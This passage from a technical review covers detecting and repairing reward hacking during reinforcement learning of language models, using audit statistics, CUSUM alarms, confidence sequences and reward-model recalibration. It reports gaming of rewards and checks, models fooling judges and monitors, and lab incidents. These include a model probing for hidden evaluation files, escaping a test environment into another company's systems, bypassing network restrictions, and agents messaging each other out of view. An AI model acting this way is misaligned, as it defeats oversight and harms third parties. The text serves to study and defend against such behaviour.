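Clustering varied with the form of the answer. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. It was also higher, at 0.66, in a partial test of a 7-billion-parameter model. Xin calculated these correlations from rule-based checkers' verdicts and the answer keys, without human labels, so they are a rough guide to what a human audit would find. Xin could not separate the clustering caused by shared prompt difficulty from that caused by shared answer formats.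 The distinction doesn't affect the width of an audit's margin, because both make rollouts from one prompt less informative.

Successes probably cluster by group too. In about 65% of Xin's groups, all eight answers received the same verdict. If every answer had the same independent chance of passing, the figure would be about 9%.

The simplest remedy is to audit one rollout from each of many prompts. Auditing a second rollout from the same prompt makes sense only if it takes much less time, perhaps because the auditor has already worked through the problem. With a correlation of 0.53, two rollouts from the same prompt give about as much information as 1.31 independent audits, so the second should take less than a third as long as the first.

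### Hacks too rare to find by sampling

If a hack occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, a developer would need to audit about 30,000 random rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer could instead search for prompts that trigger the hack, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not show how often it happens.

Importance sampling makes the failure common in a second model and then corrects for having done so. The developer samples from the altered model and weights each failure by how much less likely the original was to write it:

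failure rate = average over samples of (1 if a failure, 0 if not) × (probability under original / probability under altered model)

Suppose the original model writes a particular hack once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model writes it once in 10. Each sampled hack gets a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two rates. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will contain the hack, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

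Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on harmful replies. They shifted each model's internal activations towards unsafe behaviour and searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to get matching estimates. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so the rate on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate across a whole training set. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of failure, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

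The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. EleutherAI used importance sampling to estimate how often a 20-billion-parameter model produced reward hacks in coding problems as it learned to exploit faulty checks. To make hacks more common, the researchers started the model's reasoning with words from a copy trained to cheat. At the first checkpoint, the true rate was about 3 in 10,000, but the estimate was 3 in a billion. Most early hacks came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, and the borrowed openings rarely led to such hacks.

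The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Ranking the types of hack by their trend over the first few checkpoints placed every type that later became common above every type that did not. This was an easy test because it mostly involved separating a model trained on hacks from models trained on other data. The training was also supervised, and ordinary reinforcement learning may be less predictable.

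Extrapolation is a way around failures that the altered model rarely writes. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, started with two versions of a model, one of which had received more training to write secure code. Their method has three steps:

1. Reverse the change that the training made to the model's token probabilities, and exaggerate the reversal until insecure code becomes common.
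2. Use unlabelled samples to choose a strength at which the logarithm of the failure rate seems to change at a steady pace.
3. Label about 1,000 rollouts at that strength. Count the failures, use their token probabilities to calculate the slope, and follow the line back to the original models.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling did better when the altered model wrote nearly all the failing programs that the original wrote. In one case where it wrote none of them, importance sampling was more than 70 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. Other extrapolation estimates were further off, including one about eight times too low and another five times too high. All the tests used one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

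*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished outputs that look likely to end in failure, which avoids building a second model. All of these methods still need someone to define the failure in advance, so they can track a known hack but may miss a new one.

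### When auditors make mistakes

An auditor's errors affect the estimate just as a reward model's errors affect the pass rate. If an auditor mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, and the true success rate is 40%, the estimated rate will average 41%. The effect is much larger for rare hacks. If 1% of accepted rollouts are hacks, and the auditor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others, the estimated hack rate will average 2.9%.

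Auditors who can see the reward model's verdicts may also defer to them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models people who review an AI's answers and catch its errors with a probability that depends on their effort. If auditors in the running example caught half of the reward model's errors and otherwise accepted its verdicts, they would report a success rate of 44%, between the true rate of 40% and the 48% pass rate. Developers can hide the verdicts or plant rollouts with known errors to check how carefully auditors work, though each planted rollout adds to the cost.

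People can also disagree about what counts as good. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Having two people label some of the same rollouts helps test this assumption, but agreement doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. In Xin's human audit of 5,556 answers, two annotators agreed on all 200 that both had labelled. Xin considered this suspiciously high for a task with ambiguous cases and recommended a repeat with stricter blinding.

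Machine auditors are cheaper, but adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes. A policy can also learn to fool the auditor along with the reward model. In another study they cite, policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the separate judge meant to serve as the gold standard.

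A developer can combine machine and human audits by having a machine audit many rollouts and people recheck a random share. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an unbiased estimator for this, a weighted form of PPI. Suppose a machine audit costs $0.10 and is wrong 10% of the time, while a human audit costs $5 and is always right. With a budget of $700 and a success rate of 40%, 140 human audits give a margin of ±8 points. Spending the same money on 1,000 machine audits and 120 human rechecks narrows the margin to ±6 points. If the machine were wrong 30% of the time, the same split would give a margin of about ±10 points, which is worse than using human audits alone.

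## Deciding when a change is large enough to act on

A developer who can estimate the success rate still needs a rule for when to stop training and repair the reward model. The rule specifies a number to watch and the limit it must cross.

### Which number to watch

The success rate alone is the wrong number, as story A (real improvement) and story B (more convincing mistakes) show.

| | Start | Story A | Story B |
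|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Pass rate minus success rate | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

An alarm for large changes in the success rate goes off in story A, where the reward model is as accurate as before, but not in story B, where the reward model gets worse. An alarm for falls alone goes off in neither. Choosing a different threshold doesn't help, because the success rate doesn't change at all in story B.

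Precision distinguishes the two stories, and measuring it requires auditing only accepted rollouts. But precision also depends on the success rate. If the developer in story A switched to harder problems and the success rate dropped back to 0.20, precision would fall from 0.93 to 0.69 with no change in TPR or FPR. Comparisons over time therefore need a fixed mix of prompts. The reward model can also get worse without a change in precision. If TPR and FPR both halved from their starting values, precision would stay at 0.69 while J fell from 0.80 to 0.40.

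The gap between the pass rate and the audited success rate also distinguishes the explanations, but measuring it requires auditing a random sample of all rollouts. The gap equals the share of rollouts that are bad but accepted, minus the share that are good but rejected, so the two kinds of error can cancel. At the start, these shares are 8% and 2%. If TPR fell to 0.60 and FPR rose to 0.175, they would be 14% and 8%. The gap would still be 6 points, although J would have fallen to 0.43 and precision to 0.46.

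Precision is a reasonable default because training reinforces bad rollouts only when they are accepted. A developer who also audits rejected rollouts can track TPR and FPR directly. Label shift does not change these rates, but each estimate then uses fewer labels.

There is little reason to expect a policy's distance from an earlier version to separate good changes from bad ones without an audit. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small study of a word-guessing game using a 0.5-billion-parameter model, measured how well logged games from an old policy covered the play of a new one. Coverage fell to zero for every policy built to exploit a flawed score, but it also fell below the alarm limit for the best policy that improved without exploiting the score. None of six diagnostics passed the study's test for being specific to hacking. The study used a single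 random seed, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

### Repeated looks

Suppose a developer audits a new sample at each of 50 checkpoints and tests whether precision has fallen, at the usual 5% significance level. If precision never changes, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm across all 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Testing at the 0.1% level instead would lower the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. But the developer has to know the number of tests in advance, and the success rate has to fall much further before a test detects the change.

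Pooling the audits and checking the running total only slows the build-up of false alarms, because successive tests share most of their data. With enough checks, a false alarm is still certain. As *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains, an ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand, so a developer who keeps auditing until the interval excludes the old value loses that guarantee.

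### The cumulative-sum test

Factories faced this problem when inspecting goods on a production line. Walter Shewhart's early method tested each new observation separately. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence across observations, so several mildly suspicious ones can together raise an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review, notes that Page developed the test heuristically and that proofs of its strength came later.

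Suppose training has gone as in story A, so precision is 0.93, and the developer wants to know if it falls to story B's 0.31. The test works as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Audit a random accepted rollout. If it is bad, add ln(0.69 / 0.07), or 2.29, because a bad rollout is about ten times as likely after the fall as before it.
3. If it is good, add ln(0.31 / 0.93), which is −1.10.
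4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches the threshold. Otherwise audit another rollout.

While precision stays at 0.93, the total falls by an average of 0.86 per audit, so it keeps returning to zero. After precision drops to 0.31, the total rises by an average of 1.24 per audit. Without the reset, a long run of good audits would build up a large negative total, which bad audits would have to cancel before the total could rise above zero.

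The threshold sets how often false alarms occur. With a threshold of ln γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ audits, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states. A threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, therefore gives at least 1,000 audits between false alarms on average. The usual approximation for the delay, given in *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024), is:

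average delay ≈ threshold / average rise per audit after the change

The average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For a fall from 0.93 to 0.31, the average rise is 1.24, so the delay is 6.91 / 1.24, or about 6 audits. For a fall from 0.93 to 0.88, the developer sets up the test with 0.88 instead of 0.31. The average rise is 0.016, so the delay is about 430 audits. At ten audits per training step, the test detects the large fall within the first step or so and the small one after about 43 steps.

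Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has nearly the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes as the first result of its kind. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that this delay is exactly the shortest possible. The worst case assumes the least helpful data before the change, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls a pessimistic way to measure delay.

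The developer has to choose how large a fall the test should look for. A test designed for a fall to 0.31 would almost never catch a fall to 0.88, because its total would still drift downwards. A test designed for 0.88 would catch a fall to 0.31 after about 20 audits. Designing the test for the smallest fall worth acting on is therefore safer.

The guarantee of 1,000 audits is also very conservative for small falls. A closer calculation shows that the test for 0.88 would give a false alarm only once in tens of thousands of audits. A developer who can accept one false alarm per 1,000 audits could lower the threshold to about 2.6 and catch the fall after roughly 120 audits. Developers can easily find the right threshold by simulating the test before training.

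These figures assume that the developer knows the starting precision, and detecting a small fall requires an accurate estimate of it. A baseline of 0.93 from 200 audits has a margin of error of about ±0.035. If the true value were 0.90, the running total in the test for a fall to 0.88 would drift upwards from the start and set off an alarm even though nothing had changed. The audits should also come from different prompts, because the reward model's errors cluster within a GRPO group.

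### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each audit, that together have a 95% chance of all containing the true value. The developer can check the interval after every audit and stop at any time without losing this guarantee. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences that keep narrowing as data accumulate and whose guarantee holds for finite samples under weak assumptions.

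One standard version for yes-or-no audits has this margin after t audits:

margin = √[(t/4 + ρ) × ln((t/4 + ρ) / (ρ × 0.05²))] / t

Here ρ is a constant that the developer picks in advance to make the interval tightest around a chosen number of audits. With ρ = 6, the margin is ±0.11 after 200 audits and ±0.055 after 800. Ordinary intervals for a true rate of 50% would be ±0.07 and ±0.035, so allowing the developer to check results at any time makes the interval a little over 50% wider. For rates near 0 or 1, this interval is much wider than necessary, and sequences that adapt to the observed variance give narrower ones.

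*Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes such sequences from asymptotic ones, whose guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows. This matters for audits because developers most want to stop early, within the first few dozen labels.

Confidence sequences suit questions about one frozen checkpoint, such as whether its precision is above 0.85. They respond slowly to changes during training because the average includes old audits. If precision were 0.93 for 1,000 audits and then fell to 0.31, the average would take about 150 more audits to fall to 0.85, before allowing for any margin. CUSUM would need about 6. A developer could use CUSUM as the alarm, then run a confidence sequence on fresh audits of the current checkpoint to decide whether the alarm was real.

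### The cost of acting too early or too late

None of these tests weighs the cost of an unnecessary repair against the cost of a late alarm, which lets training reinforce more hacks.

A small fall in the reward model's precision can do more total damage than a large one before anyone notices it. Suppose the policy produces 256 rollouts per step and the reward model accepts 58% of them. A fall in precision from 0.93 to 0.31 adds about 92 hacks per step, and a fall to 0.88 adds about 7. With ten audits per step, the developer catches the large fall after about one step, but the small one has added about 320 hacks by the time the original test catches it.

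Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula for models whose data change over time:

total cost = price of retraining × number of retrainings + sum of error rates over all periods

The cost of retraining is measured relative to the cost of mistakes, so a value of 0.9 means that retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong. The method forecasts how accurate the old model and possible new ones will be in later periods. It retrains if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost, which the actual total has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

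They compared this with fixed schedules and with alarms that retrain whenever the data appear to have shifted. These are the results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall:

| Method | Retrainings at price 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at price 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift alarm (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
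| Forecasting costs | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm triggered one retraining on average regardless of what retraining cost, which was too many when the cost was high and too few when it was low. Forecasting had the lowest total cost across a range of retraining costs on six of the seven datasets.

Alarms did not clearly beat schedules. The alarm in the table had a lower cost than the fixed schedule on six datasets, but two other alarms at the same 5% level did so on only two. The schedule was also a strong baseline, because the researchers had chosen its frequency from past data.

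Most of these experiments used small classifiers, and retraining a classifier did not affect the data it received next. But a reward model's errors affect the policy's later rollouts, so the harm from waiting can grow with each step. Regol and colleagues' method also learns from a history of earlier models and their accuracy, which a developer may not have at the start of a training run.

### Schedules and continuous updating

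Retraining the reward model on a fixed schedule, as *DeepSeekMath* does in rounds, requires no threshold or estimate of the success rate. Its cost is predictable, but a fault that appears just after one update lasts until the next. An alarm saves money only if faults are rare enough, or repairs expensive enough, to justify the audits it needs.

Updating the reward model continuously, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, shortens the wait but requires a steady supply of labels. It also makes CUSUM harder to use, because the test compares new audits with a known starting precision, which every update to the reward model can change. A developer could instead test against a minimum acceptable precision.

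The developer can also combine schedules and alarms by repairing the reward model at planned intervals and running a CUSUM test in between to catch sudden failures. The threshold can be set high enough that the test seldom interrupts training.

### Finding when hacking began

Testing an alarm requires training runs in which the start of the problem is known. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* created such runs by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a particular shortcut, such as certain words or self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

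They dated the onset of hacking from two signals. The first was the average gap between the reward with the bonus and the reward without it, and the second was the share of top-scoring answers that used the shortcut. Onset was the first step at which both signals, averaged over five steps, passed their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common date as the reference:

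| Task and shortcut | Reference onset (step) | Range over 12 threshold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health, wording | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions, wording | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The format shortcut spread so gradually that changing the thresholds moved its date by 142 steps. In the other five runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, so a late alarm would have missed most of the change.

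Shortcuts that rarely appeared in successful answers early in training, including both self-praise shortcuts, took longest to spread. Those that were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones mostly spread much sooner, probably because training rewarded them along with the successful answers.

The researchers then gave several detectors the prompts, answers and combined scores, but not the separate judges' scores. The best detector was a language-model agent that could search the records and run its own analyses. It found hacking in all six runs, and its dates were an average of 20 steps from the reference. General coding agents also found hacking in all six, but their dates were 33 to 70 steps off on average. A simpler monitor, which read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three runs, and showing it the scores did not help. In repeated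 trials on the same run, its dates typically varied by more than 100 steps.

The best agent cost about five cents per run, so price is no obstacle. But all the detectors worked after training had finished and could use later answers to date an earlier change, which a live alarm cannot do. All six test runs also contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often the detectors would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking.

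### Predicting onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of reward hacking before training begins. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own easy tests, and in the rest it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

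A high rate of hacking before training did not always mean an early onset. The timing depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied even between runs with identical settings.

SimHack is a simulator that tracks the probabilities that the policy solves each problem, hacks it or does something else. At each simulated step, it samples outcomes and computes their advantages as GRPO would. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, since learning to hack one can make hacking others more likely. The strength of these effects comes from a few real runs.

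Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

The average error makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are. Both had zero error for one combination with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts and the study then counted the last step as the onset. Without that combination, the simulator is still more accurate, with an error of about 13% compared with 27% for the other method.

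The simulator also helped choose the order of problems. Four orders that looked safe in simulation delayed the onset of hacking in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems made hacking begin earlier, as did sampling more rollouts per problem.

Such a forecast could show a developer when to audit more heavily. It can't replace audits, because the simulator needs earlier runs in which someone has already identified the hacks. An onset defined as hacking in half of all rollouts is also very late for a repair, and CUSUM would usually detect the problem long before then.

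### What laboratories have reported

Leading laboratories monitor reward hacking during training, and their recent accounts describe both successes and missed warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks before continuing.

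By spring, the company was creating tasks faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including hacking and broken instructions. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. In September, Anthropic wrote that monitoring and reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

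Published hack rates are scarce. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, reports that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download material that would make the task easier. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Random audits would seldom find this kind of cheating when it is so rare, so automatic monitors have to do most of the searching.

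OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious failure. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced them.

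OpenAI found this rise only in retrospect, using a monitor it had improved with knowledge of the incident, so its earlier monitors might not have shown the trend. But one team had seen warning signs directly in late May, when it noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The company did not grasp the significance until July.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic alerts go to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring responders to justify continuing would also have helped with the warnings that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed. Neither company's account gives a hack rate at which training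 must stop.

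## What recalibration changes, and which repair fits which fault

Once the developer confirms that an alarm reflects a real fault, they have to choose a repair. The simplest repairs transform the reward model's scores and require very few resources. However, GRPO standardises the scores within each group, which undoes many of these adjustments and limits their effect on training.

### Adjusting scores for a new success rate

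Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities when 20% of rollouts were good, and the success rate has since risen to 60%, as in story A. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a rollout is good are:

odds = (frequency among good rollouts / frequency among bad rollouts) × s / (1 − s)

The frequencies are those of rollouts that look like this one. Label shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift, changes only the second factor. Here s / (1 − s) rises from 0.25 to 1.5, which multiplies every rollout's odds by 6, the same adjustment that EM makes for each guess. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so the rule becomes:

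logit(new score) = logit(old score) + logit(new s) − logit(old s)

A score of 0.2 becomes 0.6, and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.96. The correction can also lower scores. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was calibrated on answers that were right 36% of the time, then scored answers to hard problems that were right 17% of the time. If label shift were the only cause of its errors on the hard problems, a score of 0.8 should have been 0.59.

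The rule adds the same constant to every logit, so it can never change which of two rollouts scores higher. This is its effect on a group of four rollouts when s rises from 0.2 to 0.6:

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| New score | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Advantage, old score as reward | −1.17 | −0.65 | +0.39 | +1.43 |
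| Advantage, new score as reward | −1.53 | −0.23 | +0.69 | +1.06 |
| Advantage, old or new logit as reward | −1.37 | −0.40 | +0.46 | +1.32 |

When the reward is the logit, the constant raises every reward and the group mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. Estimating a separate success rate for each prompt wouldn't help, because all the rollouts in a group share a prompt and would all get the same constant. When the reward is the probability, the adjustment changes the gaps between the rollouts' rewards, and therefore how much each rollout changes the policy.

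The adjustment can also change the best threshold, depending on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to minimise the total number of mistakes accepts any rollout that is more likely good than bad. This required an old score of 0.50 before the shift, but 0.14 is enough after it. A developer who wants the highest J should keep the same threshold, because J is highest when the reward model accepts exactly those rollouts that are more typical of good ones than of bad ones. In this example, those are the rollouts with an old score above 0.20, whatever the current success rate.

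Some training losses, including Xu and Denil's positive-unlabeled loss, contain s directly, and a developer who uses one should update s. Another option is to retrain a classifier on its old labelled examples with new weights. Each good example would count 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times and each bad one 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 times. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the same weights can be used either to adjust the scores or to retrain. Retraining is seldom worth the trouble for label shift alone. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that adjusting the scores was a strong competitor to methods that retrain, provided the scores were well calibrated first.

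None of this applies to a reward model that learned from pairwise preferences, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Its training data also contain no success rate, since every pair has one winner and one loser even if both answers are excellent or both are useless. Before adjusting anything, the developer would need absolute labels to work out what share of answers is good at each score.

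### Refitting scores to audit labels

The label-shift rule assumes that the scores were accurate to begin with, which Alexandari and colleagues point out is not true of modern neural networks. A developer with audit labels can fit a correction instead:

logit(new score) = a × logit(old score) + b

The developer picks the a and b that make the audited labels most probable. An a below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle, and b shifts all scores up or down. The label-shift rule is the special case where a = 1. A developer with many more labels than the roughly 1,000 that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used could fit a flexible rising curve instead. The labels should come from the current policy, and rollouts that had a higher chance of being audited should count for less.

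An accurate refit may still leave training unchanged. In story B, 31% of accepted rollouts and 5% of rejected ones are good, so calibrated rewards would be 0.31 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. But GRPO standardises both pairs to the same advantages, so the policy would keep learning polished mistakes at the same speed. Chen and Pan likewise note that, for their image generators, group normalisation largely removes any correction that rescales all scores alike.

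A correction affects GRPO only if it treats rollouts from the same prompt differently. Suppose audits of the geometry policy show that, among solutions scoring 0.9, those using coordinates are right a third of the time and those using angles are nearly always right. Fitting a separate curve for each method would rank the angle solutions higher. This is a small step towards retraining, because it adds the solution method as a feature to the reward model's scoring.

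A single refitted curve is still useful outside the update. It gives EM the accurate probabilities it needs to estimate the success rate and helps a developer decide which rollouts to audit. In algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, it also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a reward model's errors are random and the developer knows TPR and FPR, a formula can remove their average effect. The backward correction replaces each reward of 1 or 0 with:

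corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

This correction applies the Rogan–Gladen estimator to a single rollout. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted rollout gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A good rollout receives 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 on average, and a bad one receives 0.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary GRPO cancels this correction too, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. They propose either using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, or dividing by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. In the running example, with a success rate of 40%, the corrected rewards have a standard deviation of 0.71, part of which is noise from the reward model. Removing the noise leaves 0.49, and dividing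 by that instead makes the advantages about 46% larger than under ordinary GRPO.

To measure the error rates, they set aside about 1,500 school mathematics problems, 20% of the set, and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers. One reward model had a false positive rate of 0.02 and a true positive rate of 0.61, and the other had rates of 0.22 and 0.68. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised final accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points across two small policies and the two reward models. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

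These gains probably do not come from removing noise. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by 1/J. Dividing the learning rate by J and multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by J would give the same update without the correction. In a test with artificial errors, one policy reached 71.0% with the correction but only 65.7% when trained on error-free rewards. Removing noise should at best match the error-free run, so the training settings probably mattered. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser, but a weaker KL penalty would also explain the result. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring a common limit on the size of each update raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points in a short test.

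The gains with GRPO may also be due to variation between runs. One comparison used the corrected rewards but standardised them in the usual way, which by El Mansouri and colleagues' own proof should give the same advantages as no correction. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They take the fall as evidence that the correction needs both of its parts, but given their proof, it looks like variation between runs. The fall of 3.7 points is larger than the full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points.

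A forward correction needs only the checker's true positive rate (TPR). A simple version weights accepted rollouts by 1 − TPR and rejected ones by −TPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. These average 0 for good rollouts and −0.7 for bad ones, so training makes bad rollouts less likely and good ones gain the probability they lose. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the score was 31.2 with a forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains from such corrections were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

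Both methods assume that errors are random within good rollouts and within bad ones. When the answer key contained the policy's own typical mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method on false acceptances that a policy can learn to exploit, and there is little reason to expect either to work there. As long as J is positive, the backward correction keeps the advantages of accepted rollouts, including hacks, positive and usually increases them.

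### Retraining for an exploitable error

When a policy finds a new exploit, the reward model should be trained on examples of it. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that certain words and symbols could fool. Policies trained against it often collapsed, mostly into writing empty answers. The researchers searched for strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A fresh search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so this repair may need repeating.

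If a developer has already identified the exploit, it may be quicker to penalise the behaviour or set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero than to recalibrate the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses penalties, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports setting the reward to zero.

### Retraining on old labels

When the reward model has become worse at ranking rollouts in general, the developer has to refit its weights. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this without any new labels. A small reward model can't match human judgement everywhere, so it fits best on the kinds of answer that were common in its training data. The method makes it fit best on what the policy writes now, by giving each old preference pair an importance weight:

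weight = (probability of answer A now / when labelled) × (probability of answer B now / when labelled)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original policy to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The developer retrains the reward model with these weights, trains the policy for a while, and repeats. After each retraining, the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at that point instead of the original one, because the reward model should now be accurate near the newer policy.

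The researchers tested this on summaries, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. A 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, 71.4% after one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% after two. These are averages over three runs, and the method also helped larger policies and a chatbot task. A separate set of single runs shows where the gain came from:

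| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Moving the KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference produced most of the improvement without any change to the reward model. The first retraining added only 1.1 points, less than the typical difference between runs, perhaps partly because the importance weights were almost equal. These weights vary enormously for whole answers, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into 1.02.

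Old labels also limit what reweighting can repair. If no labelled answer contains a particular exploit, reweighting won't teach the reward model to reject it. Reweighting also requires the probability that the original policy would write each labelled answer, which rules out preference data from unknown sources.

### Retraining on fresh labels

New labels on current rollouts avoid both limits. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, compared several schedules for a 9-billion-parameter policy. The offline method collected all its preferences from the original policy. The periodic method rebuilt the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, with new preferences on the latest policy's answers. The online methods updated both models after every batch. The best online method needed fewer than 20,000 preferences to match the offline method's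 results with 200,000.

Fresh labels account for only part of that tenfold saving. The best method also chose which answers to compare, picking pairs on which an ensemble of small networks disagreed most. A larger reward model simulated all the human choices, so the saving with real people could differ.

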